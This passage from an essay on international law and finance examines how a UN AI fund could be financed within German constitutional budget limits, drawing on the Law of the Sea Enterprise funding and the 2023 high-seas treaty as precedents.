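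The answer changes if recipients have a right to the money. Guterres wants the fund to be "needs-based and demand driven". That is harmless as a rule for dividing a fixed sum, but a treaty could instead require members to finance every national plan that meets certain criteria. If 50 countries submitted qualifying plans costing $40 million each, the fund would need $2 billion, and Germany would owe $114 million based on its UN share. If those countries doubled the cost of their plans, Germany would owe $228 million because of choices made by other governments. Guarantees would be worse still, because if the fund backed loans for data centres abroad, a borrower's decision to stop paying could leave Germany liable.

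The Bundestag would also need continuing influence over how the money is used, but for sums of this size it probably would not need a veto over each grant. Such a veto would defeat part of the purpose, since the UN plan promises "national ownership" and recipients would have little of it if they needed approval from the Bundestag's budget committee to buy a server.

The United Nations plan offers weaker forms of influence that might be enough. Larger donors would sit on the steering committee with UN bodies and representatives of the recipients, while smaller donors would have only an advisory group. Independent experts would assess the projects. The fund could pay in instalments as a country reached agreed targets, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has done. The Court gave weight to similar targets when it approved the Greek loans. The Bundestag could also require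 the German committee member to get its approval before agreeing to any new purpose for the money. If the funding had a time limit, the Bundestag's members could judge the results before voting on a second round.

### The seabed company that lost its compulsory funding

Governments have argued about this kind of sharing before. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats deep-seabed minerals as the common heritage of mankind. Only a few rich countries had the technology to mine them, so the convention created the Enterprise, an international mining company to work on behalf of all members.

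Annex IV of the convention obliged member states to finance the Enterprise's first mine. They had to provide half of the money as long-term, interest-free loans, in shares set by the UN scale, and guarantee the Enterprise's debts for the other half. If the mine had cost $1 billion, a country with an 8% share would have lent $40 million and guaranteed another $40 million. The convention limited the duty to one mine but did not state the mine's cost, which a preparatory commission was to work out later. A German court applying the 2011 rules would probably have asked for that figure first.

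West Germany did not sign the convention, and the United States and other industrial countries also rejected its mining rules. This political opposition, rather than a constitutional court, led the member states to remove the funding duty in July 1994. Under the agreement they reached, members "shall be under no obligation to finance any of the operations" at the Enterprise's mine sites. Germany joined the convention and the new agreement that October, so it never owed the money. The Enterprise has still not opened a mine, which supporters of compulsory funding could cite as a warning.

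The 1994 agreement also changed who controls the budget of the International Seabed Authority, the organisation to which the Enterprise belongs. The authority's governing bodies must base financial decisions on the recommendations of a 15-member Finance Committee, which decides matters of substance by consensus. The five largest contributors have guaranteed seats on the committee for as long as the authority depends on members' dues. Since the United States never joined, Germany is one of these five under the UN scale of contributions. If an AI fund copied this rule, Germany would have an effective say over spending with less than 6% of the contributions, although each of the other 14 committee members could also block a decision.

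### The high-seas treaty

The 2023 treaty on marine life in the high seas, by contrast, made some payments compulsory. Companies may one day earn money from the genes of deep-sea organisms, for example by developing medicines, and developing countries wanted a share. Because nobody knows what these products will be worth, the negotiators started with a simple formula. Under Article 14, each developed member pays its dues for the treaty's budget, plus another 50% of that amount into a special fund.

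If the treaty's yearly budget were $10 million and Germany's share 8%, Germany would pay $800,000 in dues and $400,000 into the fund. The formula has no dollar cap, and the members can raise the budget it is based on. But that budget covers meetings and a secretariat, so the payments are unlikely ever to be large enough to concern the Bundestag.

The next step is less predictable, because the members may replace the formula with payments linked to commercial success, including a percentage of sales, or with a fee based on each member's level of activity. They should decide by consensus, but if that fails, three-quarters of those present and voting are enough. A member that disagrees can keep paying under the old formula for up to four years, after which the new system binds it unless it leaves the treaty.

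Germany signed the treaty in September 2023 but was not among the 60 states whose ratifications brought it into force on 17 January 2026. The payments bind Germany only once it has ratified, which requires an Act of Assent. If the Bundestag passes one and nobody challenges it in court, the government could later cite it as a precedent for an AI fund. The precedent would be limited, because the sums are small and deep-sea genes may never produce much income. AI profits are already large, and a majority that could choose the formula for sharing them would have far more power over the German budget.

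An AI fund could still borrow the treaty's two stages. Members would start with a small compulsory payment and negotiate a profit-based formula once they knew more about AI profits. To satisfy the German rules, the drafters would mainly have to replace the four-year delay with a rule that each member keeps paying the original amount until its own parliament approves the new formula.
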